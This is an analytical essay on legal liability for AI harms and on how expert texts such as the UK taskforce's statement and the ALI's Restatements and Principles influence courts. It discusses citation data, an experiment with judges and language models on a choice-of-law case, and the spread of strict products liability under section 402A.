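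The wrong answer alone does not prove carelessness. Freshfields notes that the negligence may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system. The plumber would ask for the maker's test records. If nobody had compared the chatbot's answers with the installation manual, she would have a good case. Causation is straightforward if she would have chosen a different pump had the chatbot said no.

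The maker might reply that the claimant never read the manual in the box, which gave the minimum pipe width. This would be an argument for contributory negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages according to her share of the blame. If the judge put her share at one third, she would receive £6,000.

A prominent notice that the answers were AI-generated and unreviewed would weaken her claim, because a court would be less likely to treat the answers as the maker's own. Even with the notice, the maker might have implied that it had tested the chatbot properly. A claim in deceit would almost certainly fail, because she would have to prove that somebody at the company intended the chatbot to give a false answer, or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant her to believe it.

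### From the January draft to the final text

The taskforce barely changed its main conclusions after the consultation. According to Mishcon de Reya, it added analysis of non-delegable duties, material contribution and contributory negligence, and substantially revised the part on defamation. The first two could help claimants, while contributory negligence helps defendants.

On defamation, the draft distinguished between "primary" publishers, who create a statement, and "secondary" publishers, who pass on someone else's and have some protection under statute. It was unclear which description fitted the creator of an autonomous system. Under the final text, the test is instead whether the defendant "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company that uses AI to write articles for its website would probably meet this test. Even a laboratory that only licensed its model might meet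 it, if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. The drafters admit they do not know how some statutory defences would apply. One defence for website operators, for example, assumes that a person posted the statement and that the operator can contact them.

The personal injury lawyers' association complained mainly that the draft made other areas look more certain than they were. It called the draft "misleading" on product liability. The drafters had argued that if a fridge catches fire, it makes no difference whether the AI or a faulty capacitor was to blame, since the claimant need only show that the fridge was defective. The association replied that the manufacturer might blame the maker of an AI chip, who is probably overseas. This objection seems overstated, because under the Consumer Protection Act the producer of a finished product is generally liable for defective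 components too. The association's point about software updates is better. If a fridge overheats after an update, its owner still has the fridge but probably cannot inspect the software. It is also unclear whether the Act's ten-year limit on claims runs from the original sale or from the update.

The draft suggested that courts "may well" adapt their approach to causation where evidence is hard to obtain. The association said a law firm that took on such a case would run a very large risk, so an injured person might not find a lawyer. Ian Jeffery of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, also called for making it easier to prove what caused AI harm, the Law Gazette reported in March.

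The final text is the nearest thing to a reply. It adds material contribution to the ways of proving causation, but none of the four changes that Mishcon de Reya lists concerns product liability. The drafters also maintain a distinction between perceived and actual uncertainty, according to *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026). The distinction is fair for the careless accountant, whose firm is plainly liable. It is much less convincing for causation, because the drafters can list the methods a court might use but cannot tell a claimant whether the court will use them. The Law Society welcomed the final text but still saw uncertainty over product liability and over harm without evidence of negligence, according to *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* in Solicitors Journal.

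### Predicting and recommending

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a much gloomier view of the law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that some victims would get no redress. It also objected that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The statement's drafters expect contracts to allocate much of the liability, while the committee thinks stronger parties use contracts to escape it. Both may be right, because the drafters were describing the law and the committee was judging its results.

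The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, had already recommended changes to tort rules in its 2024 report on AI and civil liability. British Columbia's negligence law descends from England's, so the institute and the taskforce started from similar doctrines.

A lawyer advising the heat-pump maker can use the taskforce's prediction that a court would treat the chatbot's answers as the company's own, and can advise the company to test those answers. A recommendation to change the rule would matter to her mainly as a warning of how the law might change. It would be more useful to a legislator, because it identifies what should change.

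A judge who accepts the taskforce's view of material contribution can present the decision as an application of existing law, whereas one who accepts a proposed reform has to justify changing the law or leave the change to the legislature. This gives experts a reason to present a new rule as a description of an old one. The taskforce comes close to doing so with the phrase "no reason in principle", which implies that a court may extend a doctrine to AI but does not show that it would.

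A prediction can also be wrong. If the Supreme Court refused to apply material contribution to AI, the taskforce's analysis would lose most of its value on that point, whereas a reformer could still argue that the court should have decided otherwise. A group that only predicts also has little to offer where the law is clear but leaves a gap. The taskforce could report that the Consumer Protection Act probably does not cover pure software, and that the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, plans to review the point. It could not propose an amendment, because it had decided not to give opinions on what the law should be.

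## Why judges follow a text that does not bind them

A prediction about the law helps a litigant only if judges take notice of it. From 1939 to 1949, three out of four Pennsylvania cases on questions that no earlier decision had settled relied on the ALI's first Restatement of Torts, according to a study described in 1951 by Herbert Goodrich, then the ALI's director. Goodrich also passed on the story of a lawyer who spent a day in a Pennsylvania court waiting for his case and heard one advocate after another argue mainly from Restatement sections. If an advocate left them out, the judge asked about them.

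Goodrich was promoting his own organisation and did not really explain why judges behaved like this. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh 2022) tries to. Balganesh, a Columbia law professor who has advised on one of the ALI's projects, doubts that convenience is the whole answer, since judges deferred just as readily to sections that changed the law. He thinks they trusted the ALI itself, with its eminent and supposedly representative membership. One Pennsylvania court said in 1940 that it was adopting a section out of "faith in the object and character of the Restatement". A court with that kind of trust would adopt a badly reasoned section as readily as a good one.

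### Law, opinion or a choice between lines of cases

A judge can use a Restatement section as if it were law, as an expert's opinion, or as a guide to choosing between conflicting decisions. Balganesh complains that judges rarely make clear which they are doing.

Pennsylvania's landlord cases show what happens when judges treat a Restatement section as law. Under the state's old rule, a landlord who promised to mend a stair and didn't was not liable in tort when the tenant fell. In 1965 the ALI published section 357 of its second Restatement of Torts, which made such landlords liable, although most states still disagreed. Three years later Pennsylvania's supreme court abandoned the old rule. It reasoned that a housing shortage had left tenants unable to bargain, which is an ordinary way for judges to update the common law. But the court also adopted section 357 itself. More than half a century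 later, the state's judges still treat tenants' claims as arising "under" that section, though landlord and tenant law has changed considerably.

Balganesh worries about how the law develops after a court adopts a section. Normally a judge reads an earlier decision together with its facts, and can widen or narrow the rule a little to suit new facts. Once a section has been adopted, judges tend to go straight to its abstract wording. A judge who wants to change the rule then has to depart from both the earlier decision and the section.

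Adopting a Restatement's wording plausibly makes a rule slower to change, but the evidence is thin. Balganesh relies mostly on examples from Pennsylvania, whose courts are unusually keen to use Restatements, and does not measure whether adopted rules change more slowly than others. Pennsylvania's supreme court also pointed out in 2014 that the wording of an adopted section does not control later cases as a statute would. Still, the danger is greater for AI than it was for stairs, because a court that adopted the ALI's view of which information counts as a product would fix the wording before many cases had tested it.

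In 1965, the Illinois Supreme Court used a Restatement as opinion when it decided whether makers of defective products should be strictly liable. The court reviewed the history, the scholarship and the leading decisions, concluded that public policy favoured strict liability, and only then noted that its views matched those of the American Law Institute. Later Illinois judges felt free to adjust the rule. Balganesh does not object to this use, because the court based its decision on its own reasons.

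He also accepts that a judge may save time by letting the ALI group conflicting decisions by the position they take. New York's highest court did this carefully in 1997, when it decided whether a client could have its former law firm's files. The court itself reviewed the decisions on both sides before agreeing with the majority and the ALI. The Virgin Islands' supreme court was less careful in 2011. It followed a products liability rule mainly because the ALI had identified it as the majority rule, without checking whether that was true or asking why the ALI preferred the rule.

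This last use requires conflicting decisions to choose between, and there are hardly any on AI. A judge with an AI case can therefore treat the ALI's text as an opinion or as law, and only the first is easy to justify. Balganesh proposes that courts presume a Restatement is only a secondary source, compare its rules with the underlying cases, prefer readings that leave judges free to develop the law, and start from the statute where there is one. Of these proposals, the presumption would probably help most in AI cases. Because there are so few earlier cases, a judge who could not cite the section as law would have to admit to making a new rule and give reasons for it.

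### Effort, expertise, uniformity and cover

Judges are busy, and a text that saves them research is attractive for that reason alone. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) concludes that they also use Wikipedia as a shortcut. A Restatement of contract law can replace weeks of reading. An AI text saves a different kind of work, because its drafters have few decisions to summarize and mostly supply analogies. A judge can borrow an analogy quickly, but still has to decide whether an AI model is enough like a car frame for the analogy to hold, and cannot settle that by counting cases.

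A lack of cases does less to weaken the argument from expertise. The ALI's reporters know tort law far better than most trial judges, and their advisers have spent days criticizing the drafts. But, as Geistfeld concedes, their expertise is in legal materials. It gives a judge good grounds to trust the ALI on how negligence law treats foreseeable misuse, but much weaker grounds to trust it on how well a filter stops people from misusing a chatbot. A judge's trust also depends on who took part in the drafting.

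Judges care about uniformity, as do companies that sell the same robot in every state. In 1988 a Maryland court cited a rule's wide acceptance, including by the ALI, as a reason to hesitate before making an exception to it. Courts have not yet formed a majority view on AI, but the first few could still follow the ALI's text because each expects the others to. This argument has some force, but it supports whichever text comes first, good or bad.

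Judges who change the law can also soften the charge of legislating by citing an eminent body that has already stated the new rule as existing law. This protection is imperfect. In the landlord case, Pennsylvania's chief justice dissented, accusing the majority of abandoning precedent because of an unsupported claim about housing. Still, the protection is most useful when a judge has little else to cite, so of the four reasons, it loses the least force when there are few cases. Unfortunately, it is also the reason that does least to show that a rule is right. The Illinois court did not rely on it. When the defendant argued that only the legislature could change the law, the court answered that judges had barred such claims without the legislature's help and could allow them the same way.

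### Scalia's warning

In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the ALI's modern Restatements "are of questionable value, and must be used with caution". The US Supreme Court had to decide whether Nebraska, which had broken an agreement over river water, should hand over some of its gains on top of paying for Kansas's loss. The majority relied partly on section 39 of the ALI's Restatement on restitution, which allows such an award when the breach was "deliberate". Scalia wrote separately, arguing that the drafters of modern Restatements had stopped describing the law and now wrote down what they wanted it to be, so a judge could not assume, without checking, that a section "describes rather than revises current law".

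Balganesh replies that the ALI has never only described existing law. Its founders wanted Restatements to improve the law and to cover situations that no court had yet faced. Section 339 of the first Restatement of Torts, from 1934, considerably widened landowners' duties towards children who trespass. The drafters worded it like every other section and gave no hint that it was new. Judges do much the same when they announce a new rule as if they had found it in the old cases.

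Balganesh is right that even the early Restatements mixed description with reform. As Balganesh largely accepts, this makes Scalia's practical advice more important, because judges should check the old Restatements too.

The ALI's AI project is less open to this criticism than a Restatement would be. By calling the text Principles, the ALI tells judges that some of it may be new, and the comments should show how much. But this also makes the text less useful to a judge who wants an authority to justify a ruling. The UK taskforce presents its statement as an account of existing law, so Scalia's warning applies to it more directly, especially where the drafters reason that courts could extend a doctrine to AI.

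*Kansas v. Nebraska* also exposed a problem with reading these texts closely. An earlier draft of section 39 covered only "opportunistic" breaches. The drafters later dropped that requirement and replaced "intentional" with "deliberate", and nobody outside the process knows why. ALI members had asked the reporter what "deliberate" meant and got no clear answer. The justices then disagreed about whether it covered a state that had knowingly risked a breach, and they had only the published section and comments to guide them. A similar dispute could arise over the AI draft's duty of care for anyone who "releases" a model. If thieves steal a model's weights from a careless laboratory and publish them, a court may have to decide whether the laboratory released the model, with no record of why the drafters chose that verb.

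### Influence before any judgment

Most disputes over injuries never produce a judgment, so much of an expert statement's effect may come before a court rules. Parts of this process are well documented. Lawyers argue from Restatement sections, as the Pennsylvania visitor saw, and draft claims around them. In 2004 a Florida appeal court held that a complaint "stated a cause of action under section 324 of the Restatement", as if the section were a statute. Legal advisers also read the new AI texts, and law firms have published notes on both projects.

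There is much less evidence about what clients do next. So far, there is no documented case of a company changing a contract, an insurer changing a policy or two parties settling on different terms because of either project's text. We can only infer these effects, though the inference is fairly safe if lawyers expect judges to pay attention to the text.

A section approved by the ALI can change what a case settles for before any judge has read it. Suppose the pedestrian with the broken hip would win $400,000 if she succeeded at trial, and a trial would cost each side $50,000. Both lawyers put her chances at 40 per cent. A trial is then worth $110,000 to her ($160,000 less her costs) and would cost the robot's maker $210,000 on average, so any payment between those figures suits both of them. If the ALI then approves a section that favours her and both lawyers raise her chances to 60 per cent,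 the range becomes $190,000 to $290,000. If the two sides would settle at the midpoint in either case, the section adds $80,000 to the payment.

This can happen even if the section is wrong, as long as the lawyers think a judge would probably follow it. Because the case settles, no court issues a decision that could show the section to be wrong.

Contracts and insurance could work in a similar way. If a laboratory reads in the taskforce's statement that sending out updates makes a duty of care more likely, it might ask the firms that use its model to cover any resulting claims. An insurer might refuse to cover a robot maker that cannot produce test records. Legal advice could also affect negligence cases, because courts judge care partly by what other careful companies do. If enough lawyers tell their clients that a reasonable maker tests its robots on wet ground, most makers will do it,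 and one that doesn't will look careless even if the original advice was wrong.

### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

Lawyers can predict a judge's decision from a text only if the text affects what judges decide. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested this by giving 61 US federal judges 50 minutes each to decide an invented case. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving. The court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to choose which state's law applied.

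The experimenters varied three features of the case, which made eight versions. The first was the court's location. In Wyoming, a fixed rule required judges to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, which follows the ALI's second Restatement of Conflict of Laws, judges had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this flexible standard to mean the state where both people lived. The second feature was the accident's location, either Kansas or Nebraska. Both people always lived in the other state, so on that reading the rule and the standard required different states' laws. The third was whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic. For instance, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. The judges received both sides' arguments and the full texts of the real cases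 and statutes.

About 77 per cent of the judges followed the law under the Wyoming rule, compared with fewer than half under the South Dakota standard. Sympathy made no detectable difference.

The comparison between rule and standard is less certain than these percentages make it look. The published figures correspond to about ten of 13 judges in Wyoming and 22 of 48 in South Dakota. A later reanalysis put the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap at 2 to 62 percentage points. The experimenters also became more cautious. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but their published abstract reported "at best weak evidence" of it.

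The South Dakota judges chose Nebraska law, which allowed full damages, about 64 per cent of the time when both people lived in Nebraska and about 74 per cent of the time when the accident happened there. Swapping the two facts that the lawyers were arguing over therefore made little difference. A general preference for full compensation would explain part of this. So would a split between judges who cared most about where the people lived and judges who cared most about where the accident happened, since the two groups would cancel out. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the experimenters' summary published by Lutzi (2023), adds that judges under the modern standard tended to decide by the old place-of-accident rule. The ALI had moved away from that rule decades earlier, so a new text evidently does not change old habits by itself.

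The judges worked without clerks or colleagues and knew nobody would appeal, so they may have taken less care than in court. But *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman 2023) also found some evidence in real litigation over vehicle accidents that state courts favour residents of their own state.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on whether judges' opinions show why they follow a text. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges an appeal in which they varied the precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Yet the judges wrote about the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Balganesh, whose account relies on written opinions, anticipates this objection and answers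 that written reasons shape the law because they are all that later judges see. This explains well how a Restatement section spreads from case to case, but it leaves open whether the section changed the result in any of them.

### The same case, given to language models

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the car accident case with the same documents the judges had received. They ran each of the eight versions of the case 25 times. GPT-5 reached the answer the experimenters had marked as correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent of the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, and the older GPT-4o scored 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each scored 50 per cent.

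GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent by being right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived. A high score under the standard alone would therefore have been weak evidence that a model was following the law. GPT-5 changed its answer when the governing law changed, so it passed the harder test. But, as Posner and Saran accept, 200 runs of one model are more like 200 interviews with the same person than a panel of 200 judges.

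Posner and Saran also dispute the marking scheme. The second Restatement lists factors for a judge to consider, including where the injury happened, where the careless act took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. When both parties live in one state, a comment describes that state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran conclude that a South Dakota judge who applied the law of the state where the accident happened was not necessarily wrong. They quote one such judge, who noted that the two people were not husband and wife, that the woman had received her treatment in Kansas and that the car had been rented there.

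Posner and Saran have the better argument about the wording, because "likely" allows exceptions. The experimenters can reply that the state's supreme court had applied the law of the shared home state in both South Dakota decisions in the file, so a judge needed a good reason to do otherwise. If Posner and Saran are right, the judges' low score under the standard does not measure how often they erred, and GPT-5's perfect score under it shows only that its reading of the Restatement matched the experimenters'.

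Who wins this argument hardly matters to a lawyer advising a client. The judges had the same text, the same precedents and nearly the same facts, and they split almost evenly. A client whose case depended on that standard could not have known what to expect. The language model GPT-5 gave the same answer every time, so a lawyer who used it to predict the decision would have seen no sign that real judges were divided.

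### A standard of reasonable care

"Reasonable care" is at least as open-ended as "most significant relationship". The choice-of-law standard comes with a list of factors and usually leaves only two or three possible answers, whereas a jury could find dozens of different precautions reasonable for a delivery robot. If the experiment's findings apply here, a court could adopt the ALI's duty of care word for word and its decisions could still be hard to predict. Two states could adopt identical wording and reach different results on the same robot, which would weaken the argument from uniformity.

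The experiment is only loosely comparable to a negligence case. It involved no juries, but in American negligence trials the jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. English judges decide such questions themselves, but they have more time than the experiment allowed and know that a higher court may review their reasons. Lawyers can also use more than a century of negligence decisions about cars, machines and medicines to estimate what a court will accept.

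A vague standard has an advantage when the technology is changing. If a court adopted a fixed rule in 2027 about how developers must test their models, the rule might be useless by 2030, while a duty to take reasonable care would still make sense. Vague wording also leaves judges so much room that adopting a section is less likely to freeze the law.

The drafters can make the standard more predictable, without turning it into a fixed rule, by adding specific illustrations. An illustration about a robot that its maker never tested on wet ground would give a judge a specific example to compare with the case. But the choice-of-law Restatement also had comments and illustrations. One of the judges who chose the law of the shared home state relied on an illustration to explain that choice, yet more than half of the judges applying the standard did not choose that law.

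## What counts of citations and adoptions show

The American Law Institute (ALI) has counted court citations to its Restatements since the 1930s. In 1937, Herbert Goodrich told members that courts had cited the Restatements 3,482 times, including 3,023 citations by state courts. The ALI's *When Legislatures and Agencies Rely on Restatements of the Law* (2019) gives a total of more than 210,000 by July 2019, and its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives more than 225,000 by June 2025.

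Judges use these texts a great deal, but the totals do not show that they use them more than they used to, because a running total can only go up. Courts added about 2,500 citations a year on average between 1937 and 2019, and about the same between 2019 and 2025, when there were far more ALI texts to cite. The published figures also count different things.

| Period | Citations | What the ALI counted |
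|---|---|---|
| Up to 1937 | 3,482 | Restatements, all courts |
| Up to July 2019 | over 210,000 | Restatements, all courts |
| Year to July 2020 | over 2,600 | All ALI work, state and federal courts |
| 2022-23 | over 1,000 | Restatements and Principles, state courts only |
| Up to June 2025 | over 225,000 | Restatements and Principles, all courts |

Balganesh searched the legal database Westlaw in 2022 for the phrase "Restatement of" and got a far smaller number, about 9,880. His search probably missed most citations, because judges usually write "Restatement (Second) of Torts" or something similar. The ALI's total is more reliable, since its staff track and classify each citation.

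### One year in the state courts

The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2023) reports both citations and adoptions for the institute's 2022-23 financial year. State courts cited Restatements and Principles more than 1,000 times that year, including 462 citations to the torts Restatements and 175 to the contracts Restatements. The highest courts of seven states (Arizona, Delaware, Idaho, Montana, South Carolina, Vermont and West Virginia) each adopted at least one Restatement section.

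Idaho's supreme court adopted Restatement sections in two cases, bringing the total to at least eight adopting decisions, or roughly one for every hundred citations. The ALI describes five of the eight, and only one of those adopted a torts section. In that case, an Idaho landowner had put in a drain to stop a private road from eroding. A neighbour with a right to use the road believed the drain would make snow hard to plough and filled it with rocks. The court adopted section 929 of the second Restatement of Torts to work out the damages, and held that the landowner could recover the full cost of repair.

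The 462 citations far exceed the number of ALI tort rules that became state law that year, but one in a hundred is too low as a measure of the ALI's influence. The citations come from courts at every level, while the adoptions counted are only those by a state's highest court. Many lower courts were probably applying sections that their state had adopted long before. Pennsylvania's courts cited the ALI most often, 71 times. They add a citation whenever they discuss a tenant's claim under section 357, which the state adopted in 1968. A court can also agree with a section without adopting it, as the Illinois Supreme Court did on defective products in 1965.

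Citation counts also depend on what people sue over. Delaware has only about a million people, but its courts came second with 67 citations, probably because so many companies litigate there.

### Decades between publication and adoption

The American Law Institute (ALI) lists six state high courts that adopted sections in 2024-25. These are highlights, so the full number may be higher. The adopted texts vary widely in age. Minnesota's supreme court adopted two sections of the second Restatement of Contracts, published in 1981, and Iowa's adopted a torts section from 1977. Vermont's adopted a section of a 2020 Restatement on economic harm after five years. Connecticut's adopted a comment from the Restatement on tort remedies before the ALI had finished it, and Nevada's has quoted drafts of the Restatement on children and the law, according to the ALI's *The Institute in the Courts* (2024).

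A high court can adopt a section only when a case raises the point, which may take decades. Section 402A, the ALI's rule on strict liability for defective products, was exceptional in spreading much faster. A few years without adoptions would therefore be weak evidence that the AI project had failed.

In one of the 2024-25 adoptions, Nevada's supreme court adopted section 14 of the ALI's 1998 Restatement on products liability, which makes a company that sells another firm's product as its own liable as if it were the manufacturer. A company that rebrands another laboratory's AI model might face a claim under that section in Nevada if the courts there decide that the model is a product.

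### Citing and following

In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), a US Supreme Court case, the majority and the dissent both cited section 27 of the second Restatement of Judgments. The section evidently did not settle their disagreement, but the American Law Institute (ALI) recorded both citations. It also records citations by courts that consider a section and then reject it, as its *ALI in the Courts* (2020) shows.

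For court decisions, Dear and Jessen (2007), in *"Followed Rates" and Leading State Cases, 1940-2005*, used a stricter measure to find which state high courts had the most influence on courts elsewhere. They objected to ordinary citation counts because most citations are neutral. A judge may cite a decision only to describe it, to distinguish it from the present case, or to include it in a long string of others without comment. They relied instead on Shepard's, a commercial service whose editors read each new decision and label the earlier ones it cites. The editors mark an earlier decision as "followed" only if the new one relies on it as controlling or persuasive authority.

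Dear and Jessen did not count follows by courts in the same state, which are bound by their own high court, or by federal courts, which must sometimes apply state law. That left about 24,400 high court decisions that a court in another state had followed at least once, most of them only once. The median state had 453 such decisions, of which about 23 had been followed at least three times and about three at least five times. California ranked first on every measure, with 1,260, 160 and 45 decisions. Both researchers worked for California's supreme court, but earlier studies by other people had also ranked it first.

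The fall from 453 to three shows that courts rarely follow the same out-of-state decision repeatedly, so a state's total mostly reflects decisions that persuaded one other court. A few famous sections may similarly account for a large share of the totals for Restatements. But Dear and Jessen studied only judgments, and nobody appears to have applied their measure to the ALI's texts.

Earlier research on the US Supreme Court's citations of its own decisions gives a rough idea of what such a study might find. Shepard's gave a label such as "followed", "distinguished" or "criticized" to fewer than 20 per cent of the citations in one sample and fewer than 11 per cent in another. At those rates, at most about 90 of the 462 torts citations in 2022-23, and perhaps only 50, would have involved any real engagement with the Restatement, and some of that would have been hostile. State judges may treat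 a Restatement differently from how the Supreme Court treats its own precedents.

Dear and Jessen admit that "followed" counts can understate a decision's influence. A decision on business law can change what companies do across the country, so the question hardly ever reaches another court and few later cases can follow the decision. The same could happen with the ALI's text on AI.

Court citations don't capture every use of a Restatement. Several federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, took their definition of a trade secret from the first Restatement of Torts. Legal research software may become another source of uncited uses. The American Law Institute's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) says that ALI texts suit AI research tools because legal principles are fairly easy to extract from the black letter, and one such tool, Lexis+ AI, now includes ALI texts. A lawyer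 could take a rule from the tool's answer and argue it in court without citing the ALI.

### How fast citations fade

Courts cite new decisions much more than old ones. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, measured in 48 states how quickly citations decline as decisions age. They collected about 115,000 citations that state supreme courts made in 2003, about 103,000 from 2019, and about 260,000 later citations to the decisions those courts issued in 2003.

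In each set of data, citations fell by a roughly constant proportion for each year of a decision's age. If they fall by 10% a year and courts cite last year's decisions 100 times, courts cite decisions from 11 years ago about 35 times and those from 21 years ago about 12 times. The 10% figure is realistic, since an older study of California's supreme court found that the chance of citation halved about every seven years, which is a fall of about 10% a year.

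On a logarithmic scale, the curve accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation in the 2003 citations and 97 per cent in the 2019 ones. The fit improved slightly when Chang and Miller divided the citations to each year's decisions by the number issued that year, so the pattern does not arise simply because courts now issue more decisions. They also found that courts never cited 10 per cent of the 2003 decisions, and that a decision nobody had cited within seven years was unlikely ever to be cited.

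Chang and Miller also studied judgments, not Restatements. A Restatement section may last longer, because courts issue thousands of new judgments every year that a judge could cite instead of an older one, while the ALI may leave a section in place for decades. The recent adoptions of sections from 1977 and 1981 fit this view. But these examples include only sections that courts adopted, and the ALI does not publish a list of the 1977 sections that courts have ignored.

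If sections did lose citations over time as judgments do, timing would be a problem for the AI project. At a ρ of 0.9, a section that members approved in 2027 would have lost about half of its yearly citations by 2034, around when Geistfeld expects the bound volume. Growth in AI litigation could easily outweigh that loss, so the section's citations would rise even as the share of relevant cases citing it fell. A drop in citations also doesn't mean that a rule has stopped being law, since lawyers may stop citing a rule because nobody disputes it any more.

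### A hundred cases on the divorce principles

The evidence so far concerns Restatements or ordinary judgments, but the AI text will be a set of Principles. The best evidence on how Principles fare comes from the ALI's work on family dissolution, which covers divorce, child custody and the separation of unmarried couples. The ALI approved that work in 2000 and published it in 2002, and one academic predicted it would be a "resounding success".

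In *Family Law Quarterly* in 2008, Michael Clisham and Robin Fretwell Wilson found only 100 cases that had cited the principles since drafting began in 1990, according to the ABA Journal's *Worth the Effort?*. This was fewer than half the number that had cited works on torts and remedies from about the same time. Courts rejected the principles more than one and a half times as often as they accepted them, so at most 40 of the 100 cases can have been acceptances. Only West Virginia had passed legislation referring to the principles, on child custody.

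Wilson was already an outspoken critic of the principles and thought the ALI had gone too far ahead of the law. Ira Ellman, the project's chief reporter, replied that the study did not accurately measure the principles' effect on lawmakers and courts. He told The Washington Times (2009) that he could see their influence in the family law of California, Ohio, Arizona and Canada, though he was not tracking it. He also predicted that the principles would seem "quaintly timid" once same-sex marriage and cohabitation were widely accepted.

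Ellman is right that a search for references can miss a legislature's borrowing, since a legislature can use an idea without naming its source. The rejections are harder to discount, because the judges had the text in front of them and decided against it. His prediction about the direction of the law held up, since same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States in 2015. But that does not show that the ALI's principles helped to bring the change about, because family law might have moved the same way without them.

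### Other Principles projects

There seems to be no comparable count for the ALI's other Principles outside technology, such as those on aggregate litigation (lawsuits that combine many people's claims), and no study that compares Principles with Restatements across several subjects. The divorce study's comparison with torts and remedies comes closest, but it cannot separate the effect of the type of text from that of the subject. The ALI's lists of adoptions cover only Restatement sections, so they do not help either.

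Courts can adopt Principles, however. In *Cuker v. Mikalauskas* (1997), Pennsylvania's supreme court adopted several sections of the ALI's *Principles of Corporate Governance* on lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf. More than 20 years later, the court returned to one of them, section 7.13(e), in a dispute about evidence of alleged mismanagement at two Pittsburgh nonprofits, as the ALI reported in *Pa. Supreme Court Cites ALI's Principles of Corp. Governance in Privilege Case* (2019). Pennsylvania's courts tend to favour ALI texts, so courts in other states may be less likely to adopt Principles.

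The American Law Institute (ALI) is now writing a Restatement on corporate governance. It explains that the earlier Principles gave guidance when the field was new, and that the law has since developed. The ALI reports that members approved all but one section of the latest draft in May 2026. The AI project could likewise produce Principles now and a Restatement once courts have decided enough cases.

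Court citations are probably the wrong measure for most Principles, because these texts are written mainly for readers other than courts. The American Law Institute's principles on policing, for example, are meant for legislatures and police agencies. The Institute reports that some of their concepts "already are being written into law", but it names no statutes, so it is hard to tell how much the text contributed.

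### What to expect for AI

The AI project has the same label as the divorce project but is otherwise more like a Restatement of torts. Divorce law is largely statutory, so a judge who liked the ALI's formula for dividing property might have had no power to use it. Judges rarely face that obstacle in negligence cases, because negligence is mostly common law. The divorce principles also proposed large changes on questions that divided the country, while the AI reporters begin with rules that courts already apply. And judges turn to the ALI on torts far more than on any other subject.

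The main reason to expect fewer citations is that courts have decided few AI cases. The Restatement sections that judges cite usually have a line of cases behind them. A cautious judge with an AI case might prefer to cite the third Restatement of Torts, which many decisions support, even if the judge's reasoning came from the AI text.

The project will probably follow each pattern in part. Courts should readily accept that AI developers owe a duty of reasonable care, since this would change the law very little. The reporters' theory of which information counts as a product is much closer to a proposal, and some courts will probably reject it, as courts did with many of the divorce principles. The ALI's work on corporate governance may be the best precedent, because it also covered a new field and at least one state's highest court adopted part of it.

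The raw number of citations will be a poor guide to the ALI's influence on AI liability. Suppose that by 2032 ten state supreme courts have decided whether AI software is a product, and six of them have adopted the ALI's answer. That answer would then be the law in most of the states that had decided the question, yet the ten decisions might add only ten citations to a total of well over 225,000. Ten decisions rejecting the ALI's answer would add just as many. A more informative measure would be the share of courts deciding the question that adopted the ALI's answer.

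## How strict products liability spread from one Restatement section

Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, is probably the ALI's most successful text, judged by how many courts adopted it. Under this section, a business that sells "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care and even if the injured person bought nothing from it.

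Many claims against manufacturers once failed because the injured person had no contract with them, a link lawyers call privity. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010), a history of products liability, opens with a new threshing machine that broke apart on a Missouri farm in 1888 and killed a man who was helping the farmer. The state's supreme court held that the manufacturer owed his widow nothing because he had no contract with it. After a New York decision in 1916, courts increasingly let people without a contract sue manufacturers for negligence, but these plaintiffs still had to prove carelessness.

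Lahav (2023) argues in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* that the usual story exaggerates the privity barrier, because nineteenth-century courts routinely ignored it and held manufacturers liable for negligence. If so, section 402A mainly removed the need to prove negligence, which was still a large change.

### Forty cases, three of them clear

William Prosser, the reporter for the second Restatement of Torts, had argued for strict liability in a 1960 article. The 1961 and 1962 drafts applied it only to food and products for intimate bodily use. By 1964 the section covered any product, and Prosser supported it with a list of 40 cases.

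Nobody seems to have questioned the list until the legal scholar George Priest checked it two decades later. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) reports that he found three of the 40 cases clearly endorsed strict products liability and five more possibly did. In the other 32, courts had only relaxed the privity rule and allowed claims for negligence or breach of implied warranty, a promise about quality that the law reads into a sale.

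Even a count of three decisions may be too high, because one of them, a 1960 New Jersey case about a defective car, relied on warranty, which belongs to contract law. *Marching On* (Orton and Wegrzyn, 2023) reports that California was the only state that recognised strict liability in tort for defective products when the section appeared. California's supreme court had done so in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a faulty lathe.

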